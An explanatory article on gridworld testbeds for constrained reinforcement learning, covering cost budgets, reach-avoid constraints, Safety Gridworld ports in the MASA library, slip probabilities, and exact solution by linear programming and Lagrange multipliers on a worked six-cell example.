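# Gridworld testbeds for constrained reinforcement learning: cost budgets, violations and reach-avoid constraints

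## What a constrained grid environment is

A gridworld is a small artificial environment divided into cells like a chessboard, where a computer program called the agent moves one cell at a time. Researchers use gridworlds in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A constrained gridworld also tracks a separate number, called the cost, which records unsafe events or the use of a scarce resource. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost within a budget set by the designer.

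Six cells are enough to bring reward and cost into conflict:

| start | hazard | goal |
|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | empty |

The agent starts in the top left cell. Every step earns a reward of −1, and the step into the goal earns a further +10 and ends the run. Entering the hazard has a cost of 1 but does not end the run, so the agent can walk straight through it.

### States, actions and return

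The standard formal model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of test environments from DeepMind, defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a starting state. A state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. In the six-cell grid, the state is the agent's position, so there are six states. The actions are left, right, up and down, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is.

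The transition function gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. In the example, each move always succeeds. On a slippery floor, the action "right" might move the agent right nine times in ten and down otherwise. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the model doesn't have to record how the agent got there.

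An episode is one run from start to finish. MASA's *Core Concepts*, part of the documentation for an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. It is terminated if the task itself is over, through success or failure, and truncated if an outside limit, usually a cap on the number of steps, cuts it off. The six-cell grid has a cap of 20 steps.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), a tutorial from Imperial College London, gives a general definition of a policy as a map from everything that has happened so far to a probability for each available action. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, and a memoryless policy looks only at the current state. When only reward matters, there is always an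 optimal policy that is memoryless.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps into the episode by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. The agent can reach the goal in two steps through the hazard, for an undiscounted return of 8, or in four steps along the bottom row, for a return of 6. Discounting with γ = 0.9 changes these returns to 7.1 and about 3.85, which widens the gap from 2 to about 3.25. Leike and colleagues score their environments without discounting, although the agents they trained used a discount of 0.99 to help them learn.

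Designers can discount costs too, but Goodall and colleagues point out that a policy can then lower its cost by delaying violations. In the six-cell grid, with a cost discount of 0.9, an agent that stands still for ten steps and then crosses the hazard has a discounted cost of about 0.35 instead of 1 for the same crossing. The example therefore uses undiscounted sums for both quantities.

### Why safety gets its own signal

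Instead of using costs, a designer could subtract a penalty p from the reward whenever the agent enters the hazard. The short route then returns 8 − p and the detour still returns 6, so an agent that maximises reward takes the detour only if p is greater than 2. This threshold depends on the map, so if the detour were ten steps longer than the short route instead of two, the penalty would have to exceed 10.

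In a larger environment, nobody knows the threshold in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of an agent that is penalised −100 for a collision. The agent may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the designer has scaled the penalty badly, or if its estimates of future reward are wrong in situations it has rarely seen. A separate cost lets the designer state the limit without deciding how much reward would offset a given amount of damage. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), makes a similar case for convenience, arguing that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with several objectives. A separate cost doesn't guarantee that the agent is safe, because it only changes the problem the algorithm has to solve, and the algorithm may still solve it badly.

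MASA, which is at an early stage of development, shows how the separate signal works in practice. The cost does not come straight from the environment. It comes at the end of a short chain:

observation → labels → cost → constraint monitor

The observation is what the environment returns to the agent after each step, such as "top row, middle column". A labelling function turns it into a set of named facts, or labels. MASA's *Labelling Function* gives "unsafe", "goal" and "near_obstacle" as typical labels, and several or none can hold at once. The labels describe the state after the move. They depend only on the observation, not on hidden variables inside the simulator, so a danger that does not show up in the observation produces no label and therefore no cost.

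A cost function then maps the set of labels to a number. The simplest returns 1 if "unsafe" is in the set and 0 otherwise. MASA's *Cost Function* also gives a graded example, which assigns 10 to a collision and 0.1 to being near an obstacle. Under the convention in MASA's *Labels, Costs, and Infos*, labels describe what is true, and the cost function determines which of those truths matter for a given constraint. This separation lets a researcher tighten the safety requirement by editing one function, without changing the map or the reward.

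The last component is the constraint monitor, code that stores information between steps. According to MASA's *Constraints*, it resets at the start of each episode, reads the labels of the starting state, and updates after every step. The monitor for cost budgets, described in MASA's *Constrained Markov Decision Process (CMDP)*, keeps a running total of the costs and compares it with the budget. If the agent in the six-cell grid moves right from the start, the observation is the top middle cell, the label is "hazard", the cost is 1, and the running total rises from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0, that episode has failed the constraint, whatever the agent does next. An agent that stayed in the hazard would incur another cost of 1 at each step, because the cost function depends only on the current labels.

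The same labels can pass one monitor and fail another. MASA's *Constraints Tour* runs five monitors on one scripted walk that ends in an unsafe blue cell after four moves on a small grid. One monitor adds up the costs and compares the total, 1, with a budget of 0. Another compares the fraction of the episode spent in unsafe states with a threshold of 10%. This short walk fails both checks. In a forty-step walk with a single visit to the blue cell, the total cost would still exceed the budget, but the unsafe fraction would be under 3% and would pass.

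### Two ways to state the problem

Most work on constrained reinforcement learning uses the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises its expected return subject to a limit on its expected cumulative cost:

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ B

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, B is the cost budget, and E is the average over episodes. Because the budget applies to an average, individual episodes may exceed it.

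Under a reach-avoid requirement, the agent must reach a target set of states without first entering an unsafe set. MASA implements this requirement as a separate monitor.

Three policies on the six-cell grid show how these statements differ.

| Policy | Steps | Return | Cost | Within a budget of 0 | Meets reach-avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hazard (right, right) | 2 | 8 | 1 | no | no |
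| Detour (down, right, right, up) | 4 | 6 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Standing still until the step limit | 20 | −20 | 0 | yes | no |

The route through the hazard is the unconstrained optimum, the policy with the highest return when costs are ignored. With a budget of 0, the detour is the safe optimum, the best policy among those that satisfy the constraint. Satisfying the constraint lowers the return by 2 on this map. With a budget of 1 or more, the route through the hazard also satisfies the constraint, so it becomes the safe optimum.

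An agent that stands still incurs no cost but never reaches the goal. The cost signal does not distinguish standing still from taking the detour, so in the CMDP only the reward makes the detour better. The reach-avoid requirement excludes standing still directly, because the agent must reach the goal as well as avoid unsafe states.

The third column of cells matters, as an even smaller task shows. MASA's *Create a New Environment* builds a 2×2 grid with a start, a spill, a safe lane and a goal. The route through the spill and the route around it both take two steps and earn a reward of 1. That is enough to check that the labels and costs work, which is the tutorial's purpose. But a grid tests whether an algorithm respects a constraint only if the agent can gain by breaking it. This one would be a poor test of a learning algorithm, because an agent that ignored costs could pick the clean route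 by luck and lose nothing.

### From a hidden score to a visible cost

The environments in the 2017 suite look much like the six-cell grid, with at most 10 by 10 cells, −1 for each step, +50 for the goal in those that have one, and a limit of 100 steps. But Leike and colleagues handled safety differently, by giving each environment two scoring rules. The agent saw a reward function and learned from it. The researchers judged the agent by a performance function, which it never saw and which represented what the designer wanted. They called a task a specification problem if the two functions differed, since the reward then left out part of what mattered, and a robustness problem if they were the same.

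The performance function combines the objective and the safety of the agent's behaviour into one number, so an agent that stays safe by doing nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. If the six-cell grid's performance function were the reward minus 5 for entering the hazard, the detour would score 6, the hazard route 3 and standing still −20. In a CMDP with a budget of 0, standing still is permissible and the hazard route is not, even though the hazard route has a much higher return.

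What the agent can observe matters more for interpreting a test. Leike and colleagues trained two general-purpose learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and on most of the specification problems both learned to earn high reward while scoring poorly on the hidden function. The researchers expected this and conceded that judging an agent by a function it cannot observe may seem unfair, but they defended the choice because real-world designers do misstate what they want. A CMDP removes this difficulty by giving the agent the cost at every step, so if the agent still exceeds the budget after training, missing information about the cost does not explain the failure. However, a CMDP assumes that somebody has already identified the unsafe states and labelled them correctly, which the specification problems call into doubt.

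One environment in the suite, an island, let the agent observe its distance from the water, but neither algorithm could use this safety signal. The CMDP, an older formalism for which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites 1999 work by Altman, offered a way to use it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, later proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for safe exploration, the problem of learning without causing harm in the process. Its benchmark used simulated robots with continuous movement instead of grids. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Safety Gym*, acknowledged that the field had no consensus on the right formalism.

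### What small grids offer

Leike and colleagues use grids because they make the learning problem very simple and limit confounding factors. A simulated robot might fall into a ditch because of its camera, its balance or a failure to learn to avoid ditches, whereas a grid with four moves leaves far fewer possible causes. Even so, they needed a good deal of tuning to make their agents maximise even the visible reward, because both algorithms explored largely by random moves, which is inefficient on a grid. A poor result can therefore still reflect a failure to learn the task at all, which is one reason to report return alongside cost. They also describe grids as minimal safety checks, reasoning that an algorithm that misbehaves in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one.

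The other attraction is that experimenters can find the best safe policy. In the six-cell grid, the agent chooses among four actions in each of five cells, since the episode ends at the goal. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 deterministic memoryless policies. A program can run them all, record each one's return and cost, and pick the best that stays within the budget. Experimenters can then measure how far a trained agent falls short of the best safe policy, whereas in most environments they can only compare the agent with other trained agents.

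Trying every policy becomes impractical on slightly larger maps, but linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the exact solution from a list of states and transitions. Goodall and colleagues put its practical limit between 10,000 and 100,000 states. A 10×10 grid has only 100 positions for the agent, but movable objects multiply the number of states. One box that the agent can push raises the total to as many as 9,900, just below the low end of that range, and a second identical box raises it to as many as 485,100.

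## How the environments set return against safety

An exact solver needs a list of states and transition probabilities, which not every grid environment supplies. MASA, which Goodall and colleagues present as their laboratory's open-source library, includes both kinds of environment. Every environment that MASA's *Gridworlds* covers has a full transition matrix, a table of transition probabilities. Three other grids, modelled on the 2017 suite, offer only a step interface, according to the overview in MASA's *Single Agent*. A program can submit an action and observe the result, but it can't look up the probabilities. To compute the safe optimum on these grids, a researcher first has to rebuild the table from the documented rules.

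The three grids are Island Navigation, Sokoban and Conveyor Belt. MASA's *Safety Gridworlds* recommends them for cases where reward and safety deliberately conflict, on the grounds that an agent can often raise its return by approaching or triggering unsafe situations. We can test this claim by using the documented rewards to check whether the unconstrained optimum breaks the constraint on each grid, as it does on the six-cell grid.

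### The three Safety Gridworld ports

All three use the same four moves as the six-cell grid, and their documented rules contain no randomness. Positions in the table are (column, row), counted from zero.

| | Island Navigation | Sokoban | Conveyor Belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 8×6, an island with water and walls around it | 6×6, with internal walls | 7×7 room |
| Starting positions | agent (4, 1) | agent (2, 1), box (2, 2) | agent (2, 1), vase (1, 3) |
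| Task | reach (3, 4) | reach (4, 4) | push the vase off the belt |
| Observation | agent's position, distance to water | positions of agent and box | positions of agent and vase |
| Nominal states | 8 × 6 × 13 = 624 | 6⁴ = 1,296 | 7⁴ = 2,401 |
| Reward | −1 per step, −50 on entering water, 49 on reaching the goal | −1 per step, 49 on reaching the goal | 50 the first time the vase leaves the belt unbroken, otherwise 0 |
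| Labels | start, goal, water, danger (one cell from water) | goal, box_adjacent_wall, box_corner | vase_on_belt, vase_off_belt, vase_broken |
| Default cost | 1 on "water" | 1 on "box_corner" | 1 on "vase_broken" |
| What ends an episode | goal or water | goal | only the step limit |
| Default step limit | 300 | 300 | 50 |

The state counts are upper bounds. In Island Navigation, at most 48 of the 624 observations can occur, because the water never moves and the agent's position therefore determines its distance from the water. The other two counts include positions inside walls and positions where the agent and the object overlap.

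Conveyor Belt's observation gives the two positions but not whether the agent has already earned the reward of 50, so the same observation and action can lead to different rewards. An exact solver would have to add that information to the state.

### Sokoban pays for the unsafe route

MASA's *Sokoban*, named after the classic box-pushing game, bases its reward only on the number of steps and on reaching the goal, so the agent earns nothing for moving the box. The box starts directly below the agent, which can push it but not pull it.

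If the agent pushes the box down on its first move, the box lands in a corner and the agent can never get it out. This route to the goal takes five moves, the fewest possible, and returns 45. The agent can instead walk round to the left of the box and push it right, from where the agent could later push it back. That route takes seven moves and returns 43. The unconstrained optimum therefore corners the box, and satisfying the constraint lowers the return by 2.

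Leike and colleagues designed the original to study side effects, meaning damage that is unrelated to the task and missing from the reward function. Their hidden score subtracted 5 for a box left against a continuous wall and 10 for one left in a corner. The port outputs a similar penalty of 0, −5 or −10 as extra information after each step but leaves it out of the reward. Subtracting it once from the return would remove the conflict, because the short route would score 35 and the detour at least 38.

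### Island Navigation already charges for water

MASA's *Island Navigation* puts this kind of penalty in the reward. Reaching the goal in n moves gives a return of 50 − n, and since the goal is at least four moves away, the highest possible return is 46. Entering the water gives −50 for that step and ends the episode, so the return can't exceed −50, which is worse than reaching the goal by any route of fewer than 100 moves. A fully trained agent that maximises reward will therefore stay out of the water even without information about costs.

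This matches the role of the original environment. Leike and colleagues classed it as a robustness problem because the reward agreed with their hidden score. It tested safety because they also required the agent to stay out of the water while learning. An agent that explores by trial and error has trouble meeting that requirement. If it picks one of the four moves at random in 5% of its steps, it has a 1.25% chance of stepping into a single adjacent water cell on each move, even after it has learned to walk the other way.

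Island Navigation sets return against safety for a partly trained agent that hasn't found the goal, but not for the optimal agent. With 200 steps left before the limit, wandering until time runs out earns −200, while walking into the water earns −50. An agent with no prospect of reaching the goal therefore gets a higher return by entering the water whenever more than 50 steps remain.

A researcher could also write a stricter cost function using the "danger" label, which marks cells one step from the water. MASA suggests limiting how often the agent enters this zone. The highest-return policy would then conflict with safety only if the shortest route ran along the shore.

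### Conveyor Belt pays for the rescue

In *Conveyor Belt*, doing nothing is unsafe. The belt covers four cells, from (1, 3) to (4, 3), and carries the vase one cell to the right after each of the agent's moves. In MASA's *Conveyor Belt*, the vase breaks when it reaches (5, 3), which happens at step 4 if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can prevent this by moving towards the belt twice. The first move brings the agent next to the belt just as the vase arrives in front of it, and the second pushes the vase off the far side. The agent can also push the vase off further along the belt, at step 3 or 4.

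The agent earns the reward of 50 only by getting the vase off the belt before it breaks, so until the rescue, the reward and the constraint require the same behaviour. That behaviour is hard to find because the agent gets no reward for approaching the vase. If it chooses uniformly among the four moves, it has about a 10.5% chance of saving the vase in its first four moves (27 of 256 possible sequences). An agent that learns to avoid accidents by keeping still would let the vase break every time.

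After the rescue, all rewards are 0 and the episode runs until step 50. The agent could therefore walk round the vase, push it back onto the belt and let it break as early as step 9 without lowering its return. Some policies that are optimal without the constraint satisfy it and others violate it, and only the cost distinguishes them. An agent that has learned to collect the reward of 50 may still do damage afterwards through aimless movement.

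The 2017 paper by Leike and colleagues did not include this environment, but it described a related problem with methods that measure side effects against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. When inaction leads to a bad outcome, such a method may give the agent an incentive to finish its task and then restore that outcome. On the belt, the agent would rescue the vase and then put it back.

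The claim in the documentation thus holds in full only for Sokoban, where the agent must give up return to respect the default constraint. On the other two grids, a policy can reach the highest possible return at a cost of 0, so these grids are better suited to testing exploration and the avoidance of damage that the reward leaves out.

### How long a violation lasts

All three ports assign a cost of 1 to an unsafe state, but the total for one accident depends on what happens next.

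Entering the water ends the episode, so an episode's total cost on the island is either 0 or 1. The average over many episodes is the fraction in which the agent enters the water, so an average of 0.02 means two such episodes per hundred.

Breaking a vase does not end the episode, and the vase stays broken. If it breaks at step 4 of a 50-step episode, it adds a cost of 1 on that step and on each of the remaining 46, for a total of 47. An average cost of 0.47 per episode is therefore ambiguous. One agent might break the vase at step 4 in one episode out of a hundred, while another might break it at the last step in 47 out of a hundred. The second agent breaks far more vases, but a constraint on the average cost treats the two as equally safe.

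Sokoban has persistent costs too, although the agent can end the episode by reaching the goal. On the short route, the box is in the corner after each of the five moves, so the total cost is 5. An agent that pushed the box into the corner on the first move and then wandered until the limit would reach 300, although the box is equally stuck in both cases. Once the box is stuck, finishing quickly lowers the total cost, which might look like caution in a plot of average costs.

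These differences make raw costs hard to compare between grids. A single accident has a cost of 1 on the island, 5 on Sokoban's short route and 47 on an untouched conveyor belt. Increasing Conveyor Belt's limit from 50 steps to 100 would raise the last figure to 97, although still only one vase would break.

The default cost function assigns the same cost to a vase that has just broken and one that broke 30 steps ago. To count accidents rather than their duration, a designer could write a constraint monitor that counts only the first unsafe step.

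The labels have a similar limitation. Conveyor Belt's label function uses an observation that includes the vase's position but not whether it is broken. If the code allows the agent to push the broken vase away from the end of the belt, the label would change from "vase_broken" to "vase_off_belt", and the costs would stop.

In the six-cell grid, where the agent can leave the hazard, the total measures exposure, so crossing three hazardous cells adds more to it than crossing one. This measure suits dangers such as heat or rough ground, where each additional step adds roughly the same harm.

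### Grids built for constrained problems

Researchers developing algorithms for CMDPs have built or adapted other grids, usually with hazards the agent can cross. The table lists these alongside the coloured and lava grids in MASA's tabular family.

| Grid | Size | Reward | Cost | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsrover | 4×4 and 8×8 | −1 per step, 0 at the goal | 1 in a risky cell | unintended moves |
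| Box | small grid with one box | −1 per step, 0 at the goal | 1 per action while the box is in a corner | unintended moves |
| Pit grid | 12×12 | 1,000 at the goal, −1 per step | 10 per pit cell | random maps, 5% random actions |
| Constrained Cliff World | 21 states | 1 at the goal | −1 for a fall | random start |
| Constrained Deep Sea Treasure | 25 states | 1 at the treasure, −0.02 per move right | −2 per landmine | random start |
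| Colour Grid World | 9×9 | 1 at the goal | 1 on the blue cell | 10% slips |
| Colour Bomb, three versions | 81, 225 and 1,125 states | 1 at a coloured goal | 1 on a bomb | slips |
| Bridge Crossing, two versions | 20×20 | 1 at the goal | 1 on lava | slips |

Marsrover has the clearest conflict between return and safety. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) uses it to represent a rover that must reach a goal while limiting its time on steep slopes. Without the constraint, the best policy is always to go up from the start, through the risky cells. The budget lies between the costs of the risky route and the safer route to the left, so the best policy under the constraint goes up with some probability and otherwise goes left.

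The same paper adapts the 2017 box environment by giving the agent a cost signal when the box is in a corner. Again, the fast route causes the damage and the constrained optimum mixes the two routes. In both environments, the paper connects the goal back to the start so that the process never ends, and measures average cost per step. If the agent repeated Sokoban's five-move route in such a loop, with a sixth action to return from the goal to the start, the box would be in the corner for five of every six actions, and the long-run cost would be about 0.83 per step, compared with a total of 5 for a single episode.

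In the pit grid, how strongly return conflicts with safety depends on the map. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, start the agent in one corner, choose a goal at random on the opposite side and turn each cell into a pit with probability 0.3. If the goal is straight ahead, the shortest route crosses ten cells before reaching it. The chance that none of them is a pit is about 3%, so on most such maps an agent that ignores costs will walk through pits.

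Avoiding them has little effect on the return, however. A detour of ten extra steps lowers it by 10, about 1% of the 1,000 for reaching the goal. A plot of returns would show clearly whether the agent reached the goal within the 200-step limit, but would barely show the length of any detour.

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a fall in Constrained Cliff World a reward of 0, the same as an ordinary step. An agent that maximises reward therefore has no reason to avoid the cliff unless a fall would delay it or keep it from reaching the goal. Costs are negative, and the constraint keeps their total above a negative threshold, which is equivalent to keeping a positive total below a budget.

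They also start the agent in every state with equal probability, so a policy has to perform well even from places it would never normally visit, including positions near the cliff. The average cost therefore reflects the dangers of the whole map rather than those along one sensible route.

Some grids with a cost signal have no conflict between return and safety. MASA describes its *Colour Grid World* as a 9×9 grid with a single blue cell, where the agent starts at state 0 and heads for state 80. If the states run row by row, these are opposite corners, at least 16 moves apart. The agent can make the trip in 16 moves along the top and right edges or along the left and bottom edges, and one blue cell can't block both routes. There is also no penalty per step, so even a longer route would have the same undiscounted return. Without slipping, a run without violations on this grid would show very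 little about how an agent handles a conflict between return and safety.

Walls and wider hazards can increase the return an agent gives up to stay safe. MASA's *Colour Bomb Grid World* adds walls, several coloured regions and bombs to the same design. In its third version, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the colour that matches the currently active zone, so it may have to pass up a nearby goal. MASA's *Bridge Crossing* offers two arrangements of lava on a 20×20 grid. Whether return and safety conflict on any of these maps depends on the exact position of the hazards. A researcher with the full transition matrix can check this before training.

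### What slipping adds

On a deterministic grid, a careful agent can walk next to a hazard forever without entering it, but if its actions can slip, it may enter the hazard by accident. In MASA's tabular gridworlds, the agent can move in four directions or stay in place. With slipping switched on, its chosen action occurs with high probability, and the other four actions share the remaining probability equally. Colour Grid World has a slip probability of 0.1, so the chosen action occurs 90% of the time and each of the others occurs 2.5% of the time.

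An agent with this slip rate walking along a path with lava on one side has a 2.5% chance of slipping into the lava at each step, or about 22% over ten steps. On a narrow bridge with lava on both sides, the chance is 5% per step and about 40% over ten. The risk is lower in Satija and colleagues' pit grid. If the random action there is equally likely to be any of the four moves, the chance of slipping into one particular neighbouring pit is 1.25% per step.

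When moves can slip, an agent is safer if it keeps its distance from hazards. An agent two cells from a hazard enters it only by slipping towards it twice in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,600. On an open grid such as Colour Grid World, the agent can often keep this distance without lengthening its path. On a bridge it has no room to do so, and must either cross at some risk or take a longer way round, if one exists. Slipping can therefore create a conflict between return and safety on a map that has none when every move succeeds.

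Random slips can also make a budget of 0 impossible to meet. In the six-cell grid, suppose the agent slips one time in ten, equally often in each of the three other directions. The detour along the bottom row, which was safe before, now has an average cost of about 0.075 per episode, because the agent can slip into the hazard from the start or from the cell directly below the hazard. Waiting in the starting corner by pushing against the wall is no longer safe either, because the agent will occasionally slip sideways into the hazard. Every policy therefore has a positive expected cost, so none can satisfy a constraint that requires exactly 0.

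With persistent costs, one slip can affect the rest of the episode. In the box environment, the agent starts directly above the box. Even if it tries to move left, as the safe route requires, a slip downwards pushes the box into the corner, and no later action can undo this. If the agent has a 1% chance of slipping downwards on the first move, 1% of episodes begin with an irreversible accident, however good the policy is.

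Random slips also make a single episode an unreliable measure of a policy's safety. On the three Safety Gridworld ports, a deterministic policy always produces the same episode, so one run is enough to measure its cost. On a slippery grid, a risky policy may get through one run unharmed while a safer one slips into the lava. To tell them apart, researchers have to average over many episodes or calculate the expected cost from the transition matrix.

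## Solving a small constrained problem exactly

A researcher who has the transition matrix can also use linear programming to find the best policy within the budget. Linear programming finds the values of a set of unknowns that maximise a weighted sum of them, subject to equations and inequalities that also involve only weighted sums of the unknowns. The six-cell grid is small enough to work through by hand.

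### From policies to visit counts

In symbols, a CMDP with states s, actions a and a budget B has:

- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- ρ(s), the probability that an episode starts in state s
- r(s, a) and c(s, a), the expected reward and cost of taking action a in state s

In the six-cell grid, c(s, a) is the probability that the move ends in the hazard.

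A memoryless policy gives each action a probability π(a | s). The chance of completing a route is the product of these probabilities at every cell along it, and a linear programme can't handle products of unknowns. The programme therefore usually solves for the occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. The expected return is then the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r.

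Not every set of numbers describes a possible agent. Over an episode, the agent must leave each cell as often as it arrives there, if the start of the episode counts as an arrival. This rule, called flow conservation, gives one equation per cell. The full programme is:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to:

- Σₐ x(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′ except the goal
- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ B
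- x(s, a) ≥ 0

The goal needs no flow equation because the episode ends there. The other five cells have four actions each, so the problem has 20 unknowns, five flow equations and one cost constraint. This version leaves out the 20-step limit, but the answer is the same because the best routes take at most four steps.

If the agent goes through the hazard with probability p and otherwise takes the detour, its expected return is 6 + 2p and its expected cost is p. The return rises with p, so the agent should use the whole budget and set p = B, as long as B is between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.25, the safe optimum returns 6.5, and only six of the 20 unknowns are positive:

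| Cell | Action | x(s, a) | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | right | 0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| start | down | 0.75 | −1 | 0 |
| hazard | right | 0.25 | 9 | 0 |
| bottom left | right | 0.75 | −1 | 0 |
| bottom middle | right | 0.75 | −1 | 0 |
| bottom right | up | 0.75 | 9 | 0 |

The researcher recovers the policy by dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its cell. At the start, the agent moves right with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or 25%, and down with probability 75%. In every other cell, one action accounts for all the visits, so the agent always takes it. If the agent never visits a cell, the ratio is 0/0 and the choice of action there doesn't matter.

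Repeating the calculation for other budgets gives the return-cost frontier, the highest return available at each level of expected cost:

| Budget | Best deterministic policy | Safe optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 7.98 |
| 1 or more | 8 | 8 |

Running all 1,024 deterministic policies would therefore find the safe optimum for a budget of 0 or 1 but miss it for every budget in between.

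### What changes with the time horizon

The programme keeps its shape when the designer measures return and cost over a different period, but the meaning of x changes.

| Version | What x(s, a) counts | Arrivals in the flow equation | Sum of all x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at the goal | uses per episode | start + moves in | expected episode length |
| Episode of exactly H steps | uses at each step, counted separately | moves in from the step before | H |
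| Discounted | uses, each weighted by γ^t | start + γ × moves in | 1/(1 − γ) |
| Long-run average | share of all steps | moves in | 1 |

When an episode ends at the goal, an agent that pushes against a wall forever has infinite visit counts, which can complicate the problem. *Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* does not assume that every policy eventually ends the episode. It proves that the linear programme still has the same optimal value as the original problem, and that memoryless randomised policies are enough to reach it.

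*Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) uses episodes of fixed length. Its policies can depend on the step number as well as the state, since the best action may be different with two steps left than with 20. On the six-cell grid with its 20-step limit, this raises the number of unknowns from 20 to 400.

The choice of version also changes how much the return rises per unit of expected cost. When episodes end at the goal, it rises by 2. If the designer discounts both reward and cost by 0.9 per step, it rises by about 3.25, the gap between the two routes' discounted returns.

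Provodin and colleagues solve problems with constraints on a long-run average. To apply that kind of constraint here, suppose the agent reappears at the start as soon as it reaches the goal. The hazard loop then earns 4 per step at a cost of 0.5 per step, and the detour loop earns 1.5 per step at no cost, so each extra unit of cost adds 5 units of reward. The gain per unit of cost is higher here because a quick trip also lets the agent begin the next one sooner. With a budget of 0.1 per step, the best policy crosses the hazard on one trip in three and earns 2 per step.

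This method requires reward and cost to have the same discount, because it uses the same visit counts to compute both. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) study problems that discount the reward but not the risk, and point out that an optimal memoryless policy may not exist for them. For example, suppose an agent returns to the same junction many times. Crossing a hazard there adds the same risk on every visit, but the discounted gain shrinks, so the agent does best to cross early and take the safe path later. A memoryless policy can't make that switch because it depends only on the current cell. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore allow policies that depend on the past.

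### Why the safe optimum may have to randomise

In an ordinary MDP, an agent can act optimally without randomizing. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes the stronger result that a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

With a cost budget, neither property is guaranteed. Suppose half the episodes began in the bottom left cell of the six-cell grid. From there, the agent can reach the goal in three moves without touching the hazard, so these episodes use none of the budget. With a budget of 0.25, the agent could cross the hazard in half of the episodes that begin at the usual start, instead of a quarter. The best behaviour in one cell therefore depends on how much of the budget the agent needs elsewhere.

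The linear programme also limits how much the agent needs to randomise. If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the set of allowed values, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints, not counting x ≥ 0. The six-cell grid has five flow equations and one cost constraint, and the solution above has six positive unknowns. Each of the five visited cells has at least one, so one cell has two, and the agent randomises between two actions only in that cell. A second cost constraint, such as a limit on energy use, could add at most one more random choice.

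*Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives this classic bound for problems of fixed length from Altman's 1999 work on CMDPs. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K cost constraints never has to randomise in more than K states, provided every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states.

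The agent has to randomise only because a memoryless policy can't keep track of earlier trips. In the repeating version of the grid, an agent with a counter could cross the hazard on every third trip. Each cycle of one crossing and two detours would take ten steps, incur a cost of 1 and earn a reward of 20, which gives the same averages as the randomised policy. If the cost of every episode had to stay within 0.25, the agent could never cross, and the best safe policy would be to take the detour.

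### Turning the budget into a price

Many learning algorithms replace the budget with a penalty. They subtract λ, a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above the budget and give it back for each unit below. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[return] − λ (E[cost] − B)

For a fixed λ, the term λB is a constant, so maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. On the six-cell grid, the penalised return is 8 − λ through the hazard and 6 on the detour. The highest value of L that any policy can reach is therefore the larger of 8 − λ and 6, plus λB. With a budget of 0.25, this gives:

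| λ | Best policy for the penalised reward | Its expected cost | Highest value of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hazard route | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | hazard route | 1 | 7.25 |
| 2 | either route, or any mixture | 0 to 1 | 6.5 |
| 3 | detour | 0 | 6.75 |
| 4 | detour | 0 | 7 |

Each number in the last column is an upper limit on the return of any policy within the budget, because for such a policy the second term of L adds to the return or leaves it unchanged. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest limit. Here the lowest limit is 6.5, at λ = 2, and it equals the return of the safe optimum, a property called strong duality.

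The same multiplier gives a short proof that the answer is right. An episode that avoids the hazard returns at most 6 and one that enters it returns at most 8, so no episode returns more than 6 plus twice its cost. The average return of a policy within the budget B is therefore at most 6 + 2B, even if the policy has memory.

Even the right multiplier, λ = 2, does not determine the right policy. At that value, crossing the hazard every time earns the same penalized return as the 25% mixture, although it incurs four times the budgeted cost. Below 2 the agent always crosses, and above 2 it never does, so no fixed penalty per unit of cost makes the mixture the only optimal policy.

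A budget of 0 is easier in this respect, because any λ above 2 makes the detour the only best policy.

### Slater's condition

Methods that adjust the multiplier usually assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget. This is Slater's condition. The slack is the difference between the budget and that policy's expected cost. On the six-cell grid, the detour has zero cost, so the condition holds for any positive budget and fails for a budget of 0.

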